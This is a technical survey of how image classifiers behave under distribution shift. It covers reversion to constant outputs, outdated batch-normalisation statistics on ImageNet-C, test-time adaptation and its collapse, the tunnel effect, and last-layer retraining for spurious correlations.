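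Impulse noise on faces had a similar effect without an attacker. As the noise increased, the age estimator's outputs moved away from the OCS and its predicted ages rose. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. If so, noise would have strengthened a feature the network uses, while blur, which did move the outputs toward the OCS, would have weakened it. They did not test this explanation and say they are unsure why the two corruptions differ.

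Later work on detecting unfamiliar inputs gives mixed support for shrinkage. *DAVIS* (2026) found that the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the activations were higher for familiar than for unfamiliar inputs in most feature dimensions. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that photographs in NINCO, which show objects outside the ImageNet classes, tended to produce longer features than ImageNet photographs did. Its models included vision transformers, whereas all the image networks of Kang and colleagues were convolutional. NINCO also contains clear photographs of new objects rather than degraded photographs of familiar ones. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so the result shows that shrinkage is not universal but does not contradict it for rotated and noisy pictures.

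How useful feature length is for detection also depends on the dataset. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector that worked best when it suppressed differences in length almost entirely on CIFAR-10 but only slightly on ImageNet. The paper's explanation is that direction is often enough to separate the classes in a simple dataset, while length carries finer information in a varied one.

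Shrinkage can make a detector classify an unfamiliar input as familiar. The Mahalanobis method detects unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far a representation lies from those of the training classes, adjusting for how widely the training data spread in each direction. In one experiment in *Mahalanobis++*, the detector accepted every unfamiliar picture as familiar once the picture's feature vector was shortened to about half its original length or less, including zero. A system that relies on this method could therefore miss the inputs whose features have shrunk most.

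A network's outputs can also become constant without its features shrinking. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows. The feature vector for a familiar row is roughly an average over similar examples, so it depends on the row. The paper argues that very far from the data, this average no longer depends on the row, and every such row gets the same vector. That vector can have any length, so a detector that checks only for a low norm might miss these rows.

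### Using the default answer to abstain

If a network reverts to its optimal constant solution (OCS) on unfamiliar inputs, a designer can choose the training task so that the OCS is a safe action. Kang and colleagues tested this with a system that could name a picture's class or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct class, lost 4 points for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining.

They trained one network to predict the reward for each possible action, using squared error, and had the system take the action with the highest prediction. The OCS of this network is the average reward of each action over the training data. With ten equally common classes, any fixed guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is

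0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5

Abstaining always earns 0, and it becomes the best option as the pictures become less familiar and the predictions approach these averages. With K equally common classes, a guess earns −4 + 5/K on average, which falls slightly as K grows.

An ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures never abstains. Its training labels give the best action for each picture, which is always the true class because a correct answer earns more than abstaining. "Abstain" is therefore never a label, so the OCS gives it a probability of 0%. Even when the class probabilities flatten to about 10% each, the classifier picks the most probable class.

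Naming a class that has probability p of being correct earns an expected score of p − 4(1 − p), so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds 0.8. Kang and colleagues used a rule of this kind as an upper bound. They adjusted an ordinary classifier's confidence using the shifted test data and had it abstain when that confidence was below the ideal threshold. The other two systems had no access to the shifted data.

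Kang and colleagues compared the three systems on CIFAR-10, the household objects and the two datasets with new subclasses. On familiar pictures, all three earned similar rewards. As the shift grew, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier. Its lead over the ordinary classifier was much larger than its gap to the upper bound. The comparison shows that the choice of training task matters, but not that reward prediction is better than a simple threshold, because it did not include an ordinary classifier with an 80% threshold and no adjustment. They expect that specialised methods for abstaining would do better.

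Reversion makes the system abstain only if the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough. If a wrong answer lost only 0.1 points, a blind guess among ten classes would earn an average of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 points, slightly more than abstaining, and reversion would make the system guess. Reversion also does not protect against inputs that move the outputs away from the OCS, as the adversarial digits did. Kang and colleagues leave open which properties of a shift determine whether reversion occurs.

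### Why features grow in one case and shrink in the other

Rocha and colleagues, whose regression networks produced outputs that grew without limit, regard both results as correct in their own settings. They point out that softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1, that normalisation limits activations, and that a network's output on distant high-dimensional inputs depends on little more than its biases. The limit on softmax probabilities does not explain the difference, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues also concerns softmax classifiers, whose confidence can approach 100%. Normalisation is not required for shrinkage, since Kang and colleagues found shrinkage in networks without it.

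The two results differ mainly in how the input changes. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by a growing number, which makes it longer but keeps its direction. Rotation and noise mainly change the direction. The length of Wφ depends on both the length and direction of φ. For example, if W = diag(1, 0.1), Wφ has length 1 when φ = (1, 0) but length 0.1 when φ = (0, 1).

| Representation | Change from (3, 0.5) | Norm before W | Norm after W |
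|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.5) | None | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| (0.5, 3) | New direction | 3.04 | 0.58 |
| (30, 5) | Ten times as long | 30.4 | 30.0 |
| (5, 30) | New direction and ten times as long | 30.4 | 5.83 |

The last row shows that a long enough input can produce a large output even in a direction to which the network responds weakly. The same is true of the idealised network in Kang and colleagues' theorem. It is a ReLU network without biases, so f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive α, and its output grows without limit along any ray from the origin where the output is not zero. The theorem rules out this growth by limiting inputs to a length of at most 1.

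Maximum pixel brightness sets a similar limit. In the example, (0.5, 3) would have to become about 5.1 times as long to match the signal of the familiar picture, but a picture whose pixels are all at half the maximum brightness can only double in brightness. There is more room for growth if a network's training pictures were much darker than the ones it later receives. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose controller might respond with extreme voltages when it receives brighter camera images than any in its training data.

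The number of dimensions also matters. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If a layer amplified only 10 directions in that space, a random vector would on average have just 0.3% of its squared length in those directions. A single input value has no other direction to move in, so it can only get larger, get smaller or change sign.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) trained 100 small networks with one input value, differing only in their random starting points, and compared their predictions on an interval that the training data did not cover. The predictions varied widely between networks rather than reverting to a common answer. They became much more consistent when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 spread the training inputs into that interval.

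However, keeping pixel values within the permitted range does not guarantee low confidence. Hein and colleagues' image classifiers stayed highly confident on scaled-up noise even after it was clipped to that range. Scaling and clipping turn many pixels pure black or fully bright, so these pictures probably have far more contrast than photographs. That could produce a strong signal even in directions to which the network responds weakly, but neither group measured this.

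## Image classifiers on corrupted pictures: outdated normalisation statistics

Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, rescale their activations using averages recorded during training. When fog or noise changes the activations, the stored averages no longer match them, and later layers receive values outside their usual range. Recomputing the averages from corrupted pictures recovers almost a third of the accuracy that a standard ResNet-50 loses, without labels or changes to the learned weights. Methods that also adjust weights can recover more, but on a long or varied stream of pictures they can make the network give every picture the same label.

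### Measuring error on ImageNet-C

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of artificial damage to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five levels of severity:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
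- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on the benchmark's corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how a network copes with damage it has not seen. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur does not protect a network against other types.

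Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error by that of AlexNet, an older image classifier. For corruption c, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E₁,c + … + E₅,c) / (A₁,c + … + A₅,c)

where E and A are the shares of pictures that the network and AlexNet misclassify at each severity. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with individual corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

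A network can have a low mCE just because it classifies all pictures better, including undamaged ones. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of undamaged pictures and AlexNet 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on undamaged pictures from its error on corrupted ones, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets.

### Why a frozen network stores averages

The rescaling step is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. In an image network, each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern occurs at each place in the picture. Batch normalisation treats every channel separately:

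x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here x is an activation, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γ and shift β are learned weights, which let the network undo the standardisation where that helps.

During training, the network computes μ and σ² over every picture and every location in the current batch, so a picture's representation depends on the other pictures in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted a trained network's output to depend only on its input. After training, the network therefore uses fixed values of μ and σ² that summarise the training data.

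Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a stored standard deviation of 1, but on foggy images its activations have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Activation in fog | Normalised with stored statistics | Normalised with fog statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one deviation below the mean) | 0 | −1 |
| 5 (the mean) | 3 | 0 |
| 8 (one deviation above the mean) | 6 | 1 |

A typical value enters the next step, usually a ReLU, as 3 instead of 0. If γ is 1, β is 0 and the activations follow a bell curve, the ReLU sets half of them to zero on familiar pictures but only about 16% in fog. Training fitted the later weights to the pattern from familiar pictures, where half the values are zero.

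The mismatch can also destroy information. If a corruption instead gives the channel a mean of −2 and a deviation of 0.5, the stored statistics turn its values into numbers around −4, and the ReLU sets nearly all of them to zero. The channel then looks the same for every picture, although its values differed before normalisation. A probe on a later layer might find nothing, even though the fault lies in the channel's outdated mean and deviation. The shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured are a separate problem, which also occurs in networks without batch normalisation.

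### Replacing the stored statistics

The obvious repair is to compute μ and σ² from the corrupted pictures. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mixed the old and new values:

μ = N/(N + n) × μ_old + n/(N + n) × μ_new

The variance follows the same rule. Here n is the number of corrupted pictures, and N is the number of pictures the old statistics count for. With N = 0 the network uses only the new statistics, and with a very large N it keeps the old ones. In the fog example, N = 16 and n = 8 give a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.67, so a typical activation of 5 is normalised to about 1.0. Raising n to 48 brings that value down to about 0.3.

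Using all 50,000 pictures with a given corruption and severity, Schneider and colleagues lowered the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. Eight pictures were enough for most of the gain, giving an mCE of 65.0 and an accuracy of 48.6%. A single picture lowered the mCE to 71.4 when N was 16, since one picture supplies a value for every location in a channel. Without the old statistics, the network needed about eight pictures to match its original score, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32.

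The repair helped all 25 architectures tested, typically lowering mCE by about 10 points. It also helped networks already trained on heavily distorted images. The mCE of the best of these, a larger network called ResNeXt-101, fell from 44.5 to 38.0.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, obtained a similar gain with 32 pictures, from 39.2% to 48.7%. They also compared ResNet-50's layer outputs for clean pictures and versions with Gaussian noise, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity fell as the noise became more severe. Replacing the statistics raised it at all five severities, so the features of noisy pictures became closer in direction to those of clean ones. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so it does not measure changes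 in feature norms.

Other measurements help explain why a few arbitrary pictures are enough. At a randomly chosen layer, means and variances were similar across batches of different clean pictures and across batches of different noisy pictures, but differed more between clean and noisy batches. These statistics therefore depend more on whether the pictures are clean or noisy than on which objects they show.

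### What the recovery shows

New statistics shift and rescale each channel in the same way for every picture in a batch, so they carry no information about which picture shows a dog. Schneider and colleagues therefore conclude that the corrupted pictures still contain the features the network relies on, at least to the extent that accuracy recovers.

In their figures for the standard ResNet-50, accuracy is 76.1% on undamaged pictures, 39.2% on corrupted ones, and 50.7% on corrupted ones after the repair. New statistics therefore recover 11.5 of the 36.9 points lost, or 31%, which does not support their further suggestion that changed means and variances explain most of the loss.

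The other 25 points could have several causes. Heavy noise may hide details that the network needs. A corruption may also change how channels vary together, which adjusting each channel's mean and variance separately cannot correct. Schneider and colleagues found that error was higher the further a corruption moved the statistics from their stored values, both before and after the repair. That fits both explanations, since a corruption that moves the statistics further probably also does more damage of other kinds.

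The repair depends on the pictures in a batch sharing the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics only reduced the error from 61.1% to 60.9%. For example, if half the pictures move a channel's mean from 2 to 5 and the other half move it to −1, the batch mean is still 2, so using it corrects neither half.

After the repair, the error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual settings, it fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the learned features are the main problem on these two sets. That may be right, but the repair also failed on the shuffled pictures, even though it had handled the same corruptions well separately, so its failure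 on a varied set doesn't show that the features are missing.

Broader training data can make the repair unnecessary. New statistics lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. For the same architecture trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, new statistics lowered the mCE only from 51.7 to 51.6, and for a larger version they raised it from 45.7 to 47.3. The stored statistics of the networks trained on Instagram pictures were probably already suitable for corrupted pictures.

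### Adjusting weights by minimising entropy

Test-time adaptation changes a network while it is in use, with only the incoming pictures to learn from. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, start with new statistics from each batch and then also adjust the scales γ and shifts β. These make up less than 1% of the network's weights. The adjustment lowers the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

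where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy measures indecision. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0.69, 90% and 10% give 0.33, and complete certainty gives 0.

Entropy can stand in for the missing labels because it tends to rise and fall with error. Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions on corrupted pictures were more often correct, and that heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. For each batch, Tent makes predictions, computes how small changes in γ and β would affect H, and moves them in the direction that lowers H. The new values apply from the next batch.

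On ImageNet-C, updating the normalisation statistics alone gave an average error of 49.9%, and Tent reduced it to 44.0%. On a network trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass. On the reverse shift, which is much harder, the unadapted network was wrong 71.3% of the time, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. Tent makes the network more confident, which can reinforce mistakes when most of the confident answers are wrong.

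On small photographs with Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues found that updating the normalisation statistics moved the features back towards those of clean pictures, whereas Tent moved them further from the clean features and closer to those of a network adapted with the correct labels. A repair can therefore make features more useful to the readout without restoring them to their original form.

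### Collapse to one answer

Tent's objective doesn't use the correct labels, so a network can lower its entropy without becoming more accurate. It can increase its scales, which widens the gaps between class scores, or shift its features towards one class for every picture. A network that labels every picture "beaver" with complete certainty has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. Wang and colleagues expected that sharing the adjustments across a batch would prevent this kind of solution.

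Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this collapse in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they ran Tent on pictures with Gaussian noise. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from groups of channels within each picture. The network adapted normally at noise severity 3, but at severity 5 it came to predict the same class for every picture. The gradient, which determines the size of each adjustment, suddenly grew and then fell almost to zero. A collapsed network can therefore stay collapsed, because its predictions have near-zero entropy and the resulting gradient is too small to move the weights back.

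A collapsed network gives the same answer for every image, assigning nearly 100% probability to one class. The optimal constant solution would instead assign 0.1% to each of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes.

Niu and colleagues also mixed the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in one stream and compared three kinds of normalisation. The vision transformer they tested uses layer normalisation. SAR is their more conservative version of Tent.

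| Network and normalisation | Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Accuracy with Tent | Accuracy with SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 3 | 39.7% | 41.1% | Not tested |
| ResNet-50, batch | 5 | 18.0% | 2.3% | Not tested |
| ResNet-50, group | 3 | 54.0% | 33.1% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50, group | 5 | 30.6% | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 3 | 53.8% | 70.2% | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer, layer | 5 | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

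Accuracy also depends on the order of the pictures and the number in each batch. When the pictures arrived one class at a time, Tent reduced the batch-normalised network's accuracy at severity 5 from 18.0% to 2.1%. If a batch contains only dogs, a channel that responds to fur has a high average, and subtracting that average removes much of the signal that separates dogs from tools. With one picture per batch, accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing.

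A stream can also be too long. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built test streams of 7.5 million pictures in which one corruption gradually replaces another while the overall difficulty stays the same. They compared these with an older test of 750,000 pictures that runs through the 15 corruptions at full severity. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50, with the long streams at medium difficulty.

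| Method | 750,000 pictures | 7.5 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive predictions) | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA (ETA plus a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb (ETA plus regular resets) | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA did well on the shorter test but failed almost completely on the longer one, so a method can perform well over several hundred thousand pictures and still be unstable. Updating only the statistics did not cause collapse in either test. The network recomputes them for each batch, so a bad batch does no lasting harm, whereas Tent and ETA build each weight adjustment on the previous ones. Game-playing agents that keep learning during a shift can suffer lasting damage for a similar reason.

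Press and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a toy model with one batch normalisation layer and one linear layer. Depending on the noise in the data, accuracy under entropy minimisation either settled at a high level or rose at first and then collapsed. The weights kept growing during adaptation in both the toy model and a real network. In the real network, they became extremely large only after accuracy had collapsed, so monitoring their size would detect the collapse too late.

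### Filters and resets

SAR has three safeguards. It skips pictures whose predictions have entropy above 40% of the maximum, which removes some of the ones that produce large, disruptive gradients. It also favours weights at which entropy would stay low even if the weights changed slightly, so a bad update does less harm. Finally, it restores the original γ and β when the running average of entropy becomes suspiciously low.

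Niu and colleagues added these steps one at a time on the vision transformer, with pictures in class order. Average accuracy was 47.6% with plain entropy minimisation, 53.1% with the filter, 54.5% with the second safeguard added and 58.2% with resets as well. The last gain came from snow and frost, where the first two safeguards had failed and resets raised accuracy from about 20% to nearly 50%.

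RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, after every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA adapts quickly. On corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 pictures and then declined more slowly than it had improved. RDumb matched or beat the more elaborate methods on their main ResNet-50 tests. On the hardest streams, however, a Swin transformer was less accurate with RDumb (8.0%) than without adaptation (9.3%).

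*Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a later paper on SAR, reports that the filter and the preference for stable weights together keep the gradients in a normal range. But it lists exceptions for the vision transformer on snow and frost when pictures arrive in class order, and on frost when they arrive one at a time.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that accuracy also declined over long runs on images without artificial corruptions, including artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. The decline also affected newer methods that take their training targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, which in theory should prevent it. The paper criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and because one reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. Its own method performed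 about as well as RDumb and has no interval to tune, so it improved steadiness and convenience more than accuracy.

### Networks with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation computes its mean and variance from the current input and stores neither, so these statistics cannot become outdated. Vision transformers and most language models use it or a close variant, so the repair that Schneider and colleagues tested, which replaces stored statistics, does not apply to them.

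Corruption can still shift the features of networks that use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation turns the representation (1, 2, 3) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Fog that adds 3 to every coordinate leaves this result unchanged, but fog that adds 3 only to the first coordinate produces (4, 2, 3), which normalises to (1.22, −1.22, 0), so all three values change. Batch normalisation treats each channel separately, so with statistics recomputed on the foggy pictures, it could remove that shift if the shift were the same in every picture.

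Schneider and colleagues compared ResNet-50s with different normalisation methods to see whether removing stored statistics solves the problem. Group normalisation gave an mCE of 72.4, which is better than batch normalisation with old statistics (76.7) but worse than batch normalisation with new ones (62.2). They suggest that networks without batch normalisation undergo a similar internal shift, which is harder to repair because it is no longer confined to a set of averages that can be replaced. They did not run this comparison for layer normalisation.

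Tent can also adjust the scales and shifts in layer-normalised networks, so these networks can gain from adaptation but can still collapse. In tests by Niu and colleagues, they handled small batches and pictures in class order better than batch-normalised networks did. But the two kinds of normalisation came with different architectures, which may explain part of the difference. On the long streams at medium difficulty, a vision transformer had an accuracy of 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb. EATA's weight penalty, which had protected the ResNet-50, did not stop the transformer's accuracy from falling below its unadapted level.

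## Image classifiers on new classes and backgrounds: what a refitted readout recovers

Refitting a classifier's last layer on pictures of a new kind tests how much useful information its features still contain. When a classifier of small photographs is tested on classes absent from its training data, its final features often contain less usable information than those from an intermediate layer, and a new last layer cannot recover the difference. Refitting does recover most of the accuracy that a bird classifier loses when familiar birds appear against misleading backgrounds. How much a new last layer recovers depends largely on whether the information needed for the new pictures also helped to separate the training classes.

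### Probing every layer on unseen classes

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear probe to each layer of several trained image classifiers. These were fully connected networks, VGG-19 (a 19-layer convolutional network) and ResNet-34 (a shallower relative of ResNet-50), trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CINIC-10, a larger ten-class dataset. On the training classes, probes partway through a network were already almost as accurate as the whole network.

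| Network | Training pictures | First layer whose probe reaches 95% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Accuracy on the training classes changes little in the tunnel, but the representations become much simpler. They measured feature rank, the number of directions whose variance was more than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19 and the fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. It stayed higher in ResNet-34 and rose briefly at layer 29. In VGG-19, the representations of pictures from the same class also moved closer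 together, while the centres of the classes moved apart.

To test the features on new classes, they froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, around layer 7 in VGG-19, then fell across the tunnel's layers along with the feature rank. Training on CIFAR-100 and fitting probes on CIFAR-10 gave the same pattern. Networks trained on fewer of the CIFAR-100 classes had longer tunnels and did worse on the new classes.

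The fall also appeared when the probes used datasets of flowers, food, pets and other images. It was smallest on STL-10, where nine of the ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10. This suggests that the late layers mainly lose distinctions that the training classes did not require.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which reduced its accuracy on the first five from 92% to about 51%. They then fitted a new linear readout to images of the first five classes. The readout reached 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor, but 56.1% when attached after the tunnel, which they had restored from the first round of training. The tunnel therefore lowered the accuracy a linear readout could reach by about 18 points.

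In a later study, Harun and colleagues averaged each channel to a single number before fitting their probes and still found the fall in many networks. Late layers in the kinds of network they used have at least as many channels as early ones, so probes on early layers had no more numbers to work with than probes on late layers. This reduces the concern that the fall occurs because early layers of a convolutional network usually have more activations than late ones.

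### Which networks have a tunnel

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. They trained most of the networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They used both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested each network on eight datasets of unfamiliar images.

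Harun and colleagues measured the tunnel by its effect on unfamiliar pictures:

accuracy retained = 100 × (probe accuracy at the last representation) / (probe accuracy at the best layer)

If a probe reaches 60% accuracy at its best layer and 45% at the last, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. This measure is more direct than the 95% rule, which uses only the training classes. In one network, accuracy on unfamiliar pictures began to fall at layer 9, but the tunnel started at layer 14 according to the 95% rule.

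Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% on average, 13 retained 80–90%, eight retained 90–95% and four retained at least 95%. These proportions depend on the settings the researchers chose to test, so they are not estimates for networks in general use, and the paired comparisons are more informative.

| Comparison | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Without random crops and flips during training | 64.3% |
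| With random crops and flips | 78.4% |
| VGG with 17 layers | 69.4% |
| VGG with 11 layers | 89.2% |
| VGG that shrinks small pictures in its first stages | 64.9% |
| VGG that keeps them at full size there | 84.4% |

The number of classes also had a large effect. Harun and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on 10,000 pictures divided among 10, 50 or 100 classes, and the tunnel became much weaker as the number of classes rose. With 100 classes, raising the number of pictures per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference.

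The effect of image resolution depends on the measure. Raising the width of the pictures from 32 to 224 pixels had only a small effect on the percentage retained, and raising it from 32 to 64 had no significant effect. Higher resolution had a large effect on a measure that combines actual accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. The percentage retained compares a network only with its own best layer, so it does not change when every layer improves equally.

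Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to networks having more capacity than their task requires. Harun and colleagues found that excess capacity played a minor role compared with the training data. In their revised hypothesis, the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images and, with enough diversity, takes up the whole network.

They also repeated the two-round training experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100. With pictures 224 pixels wide, a new readout reached 57.2% accuracy on the first set when attached after the tunnel and 52.5% when attached before it, the opposite of the result on CIFAR-10. The late layers had learned something useful for these classes, even though the 95% rule counted them as part of the tunnel.

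### Birds on the wrong background

With new classes, the readout has to change because it has no output for them. The Waterbirds dataset (Sagawa et al., 2019) instead keeps the same two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and changes how often each appears with each background. Its images show birds cut out of one collection of photographs and pasted onto landscapes from another. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but in only half of the validation and test pictures (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

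The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, usually one with mismatched backgrounds. The two mismatched groups have only 184 and 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so a classifier can score well overall while failing on both.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of this dataset. They tested each network on the normal pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

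| Training backgrounds that match the bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

On grey backgrounds, the three networks differed by only one percentage point. So all of them could recognise the birds, and the failures on normal pictures happened because the background affected the final answer more than the bird did.

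Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this with a method they call Deep Feature Reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary, unbalanced pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take validation pictures with equal numbers from all four groups, and fit a new linear readout to their representations.
4. Repeat the third step ten times with different balanced samples, and average the weights.

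The new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than the 91.4% from Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups where it does worst. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background is a useful clue for most training pictures. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

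An example shows why the bird features must have been present before the refit. Suppose the representation is (b, g), where b is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and g is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A readout that predicts "waterbird" when b + 2g is positive gives a waterbird on land a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and misclassifies it. Changing the readout to b alone corrects every such error without changing the representation.

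If the representation contained only g, a waterbird and a landbird on the same background would produce the same number, so any readout would give them the same label. A readout that labels 70% of pictures with land backgrounds "waterbird" would be right about 70% of the waterbirds there and 30% of the landbirds. The two accuracies always sum to 100%, so worst-group accuracy couldn't exceed 50%. A worst-group accuracy of 92.9% is possible only if the frozen representation distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds.

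### What refitting cannot establish

The refit shows that the information was present, but not that the network learned it from Waterbirds. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and probes can score well even on networks with random weights. To address this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from random weights. The top half of each training picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that are harder to tell apart, such as the digits 7 and 9, a coat and a dress, or a car and a truck. The bottom half always determined the correct label, and the top half agreed with that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

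At 100%, the network used only the easy digit, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. A new readout then distinguished 7 from 9 with 99% accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a comparison network on the top digits alone and refitted its readout in the same way. It reached 92.5%, so most of the 99% did not require training on the bottom half. For clothes and vehicles, the first network with its new readout did no better than the comparison network, which reached 92.1% and 61.4%. The high accuracy for clothes therefore does not show that the first network had learned anything specific to coats and dresses.

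When the easy digit was right 95% or 99% of the time, the refitted readouts beat the comparison on all three tasks and came close to the accuracy of networks trained without that digit. So the few counterexamples were enough for the network to learn the harder distinction.

Refitting is also less effective when the original network has learned to rely heavily on one kind of feature. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

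The gain on corrupted pictures was also small. Refitting the readout on a mixture of ordinary and altered pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.8% to 40.7%, whereas training the whole network on that mixture gave 45.7%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics helps much more, but it requires corrupted pictures, which this refit did not.

### Why the two experiments give different answers

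A classifier's training loss depends on whether it separates the training classes. In Waterbirds, bird shape helps separate them because it always predicts the correct label, while the background predicts the wrong one in 240 pictures. Training therefore favours keeping bird features, even if the readout gives more weight to the background. In the version where every background matches the bird, the bird still predicts the label perfectly, and the network already had bird features from ImageNet.

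Distinguishing new classes may require features that did not help separate the training classes. Suppose a layer partway through a CIFAR-10 classifier represents pictures as (a, c), where a separates aeroplanes from cats and c records how round the object is. That separation doesn't require c, so later layers can reduce c to zero without adding errors, which also makes the training classes more compact. If apples produce (0.5, 1) and castles (0.5, −1), both become (0.5, 0) by the final layer, and no new readout there can separate them.

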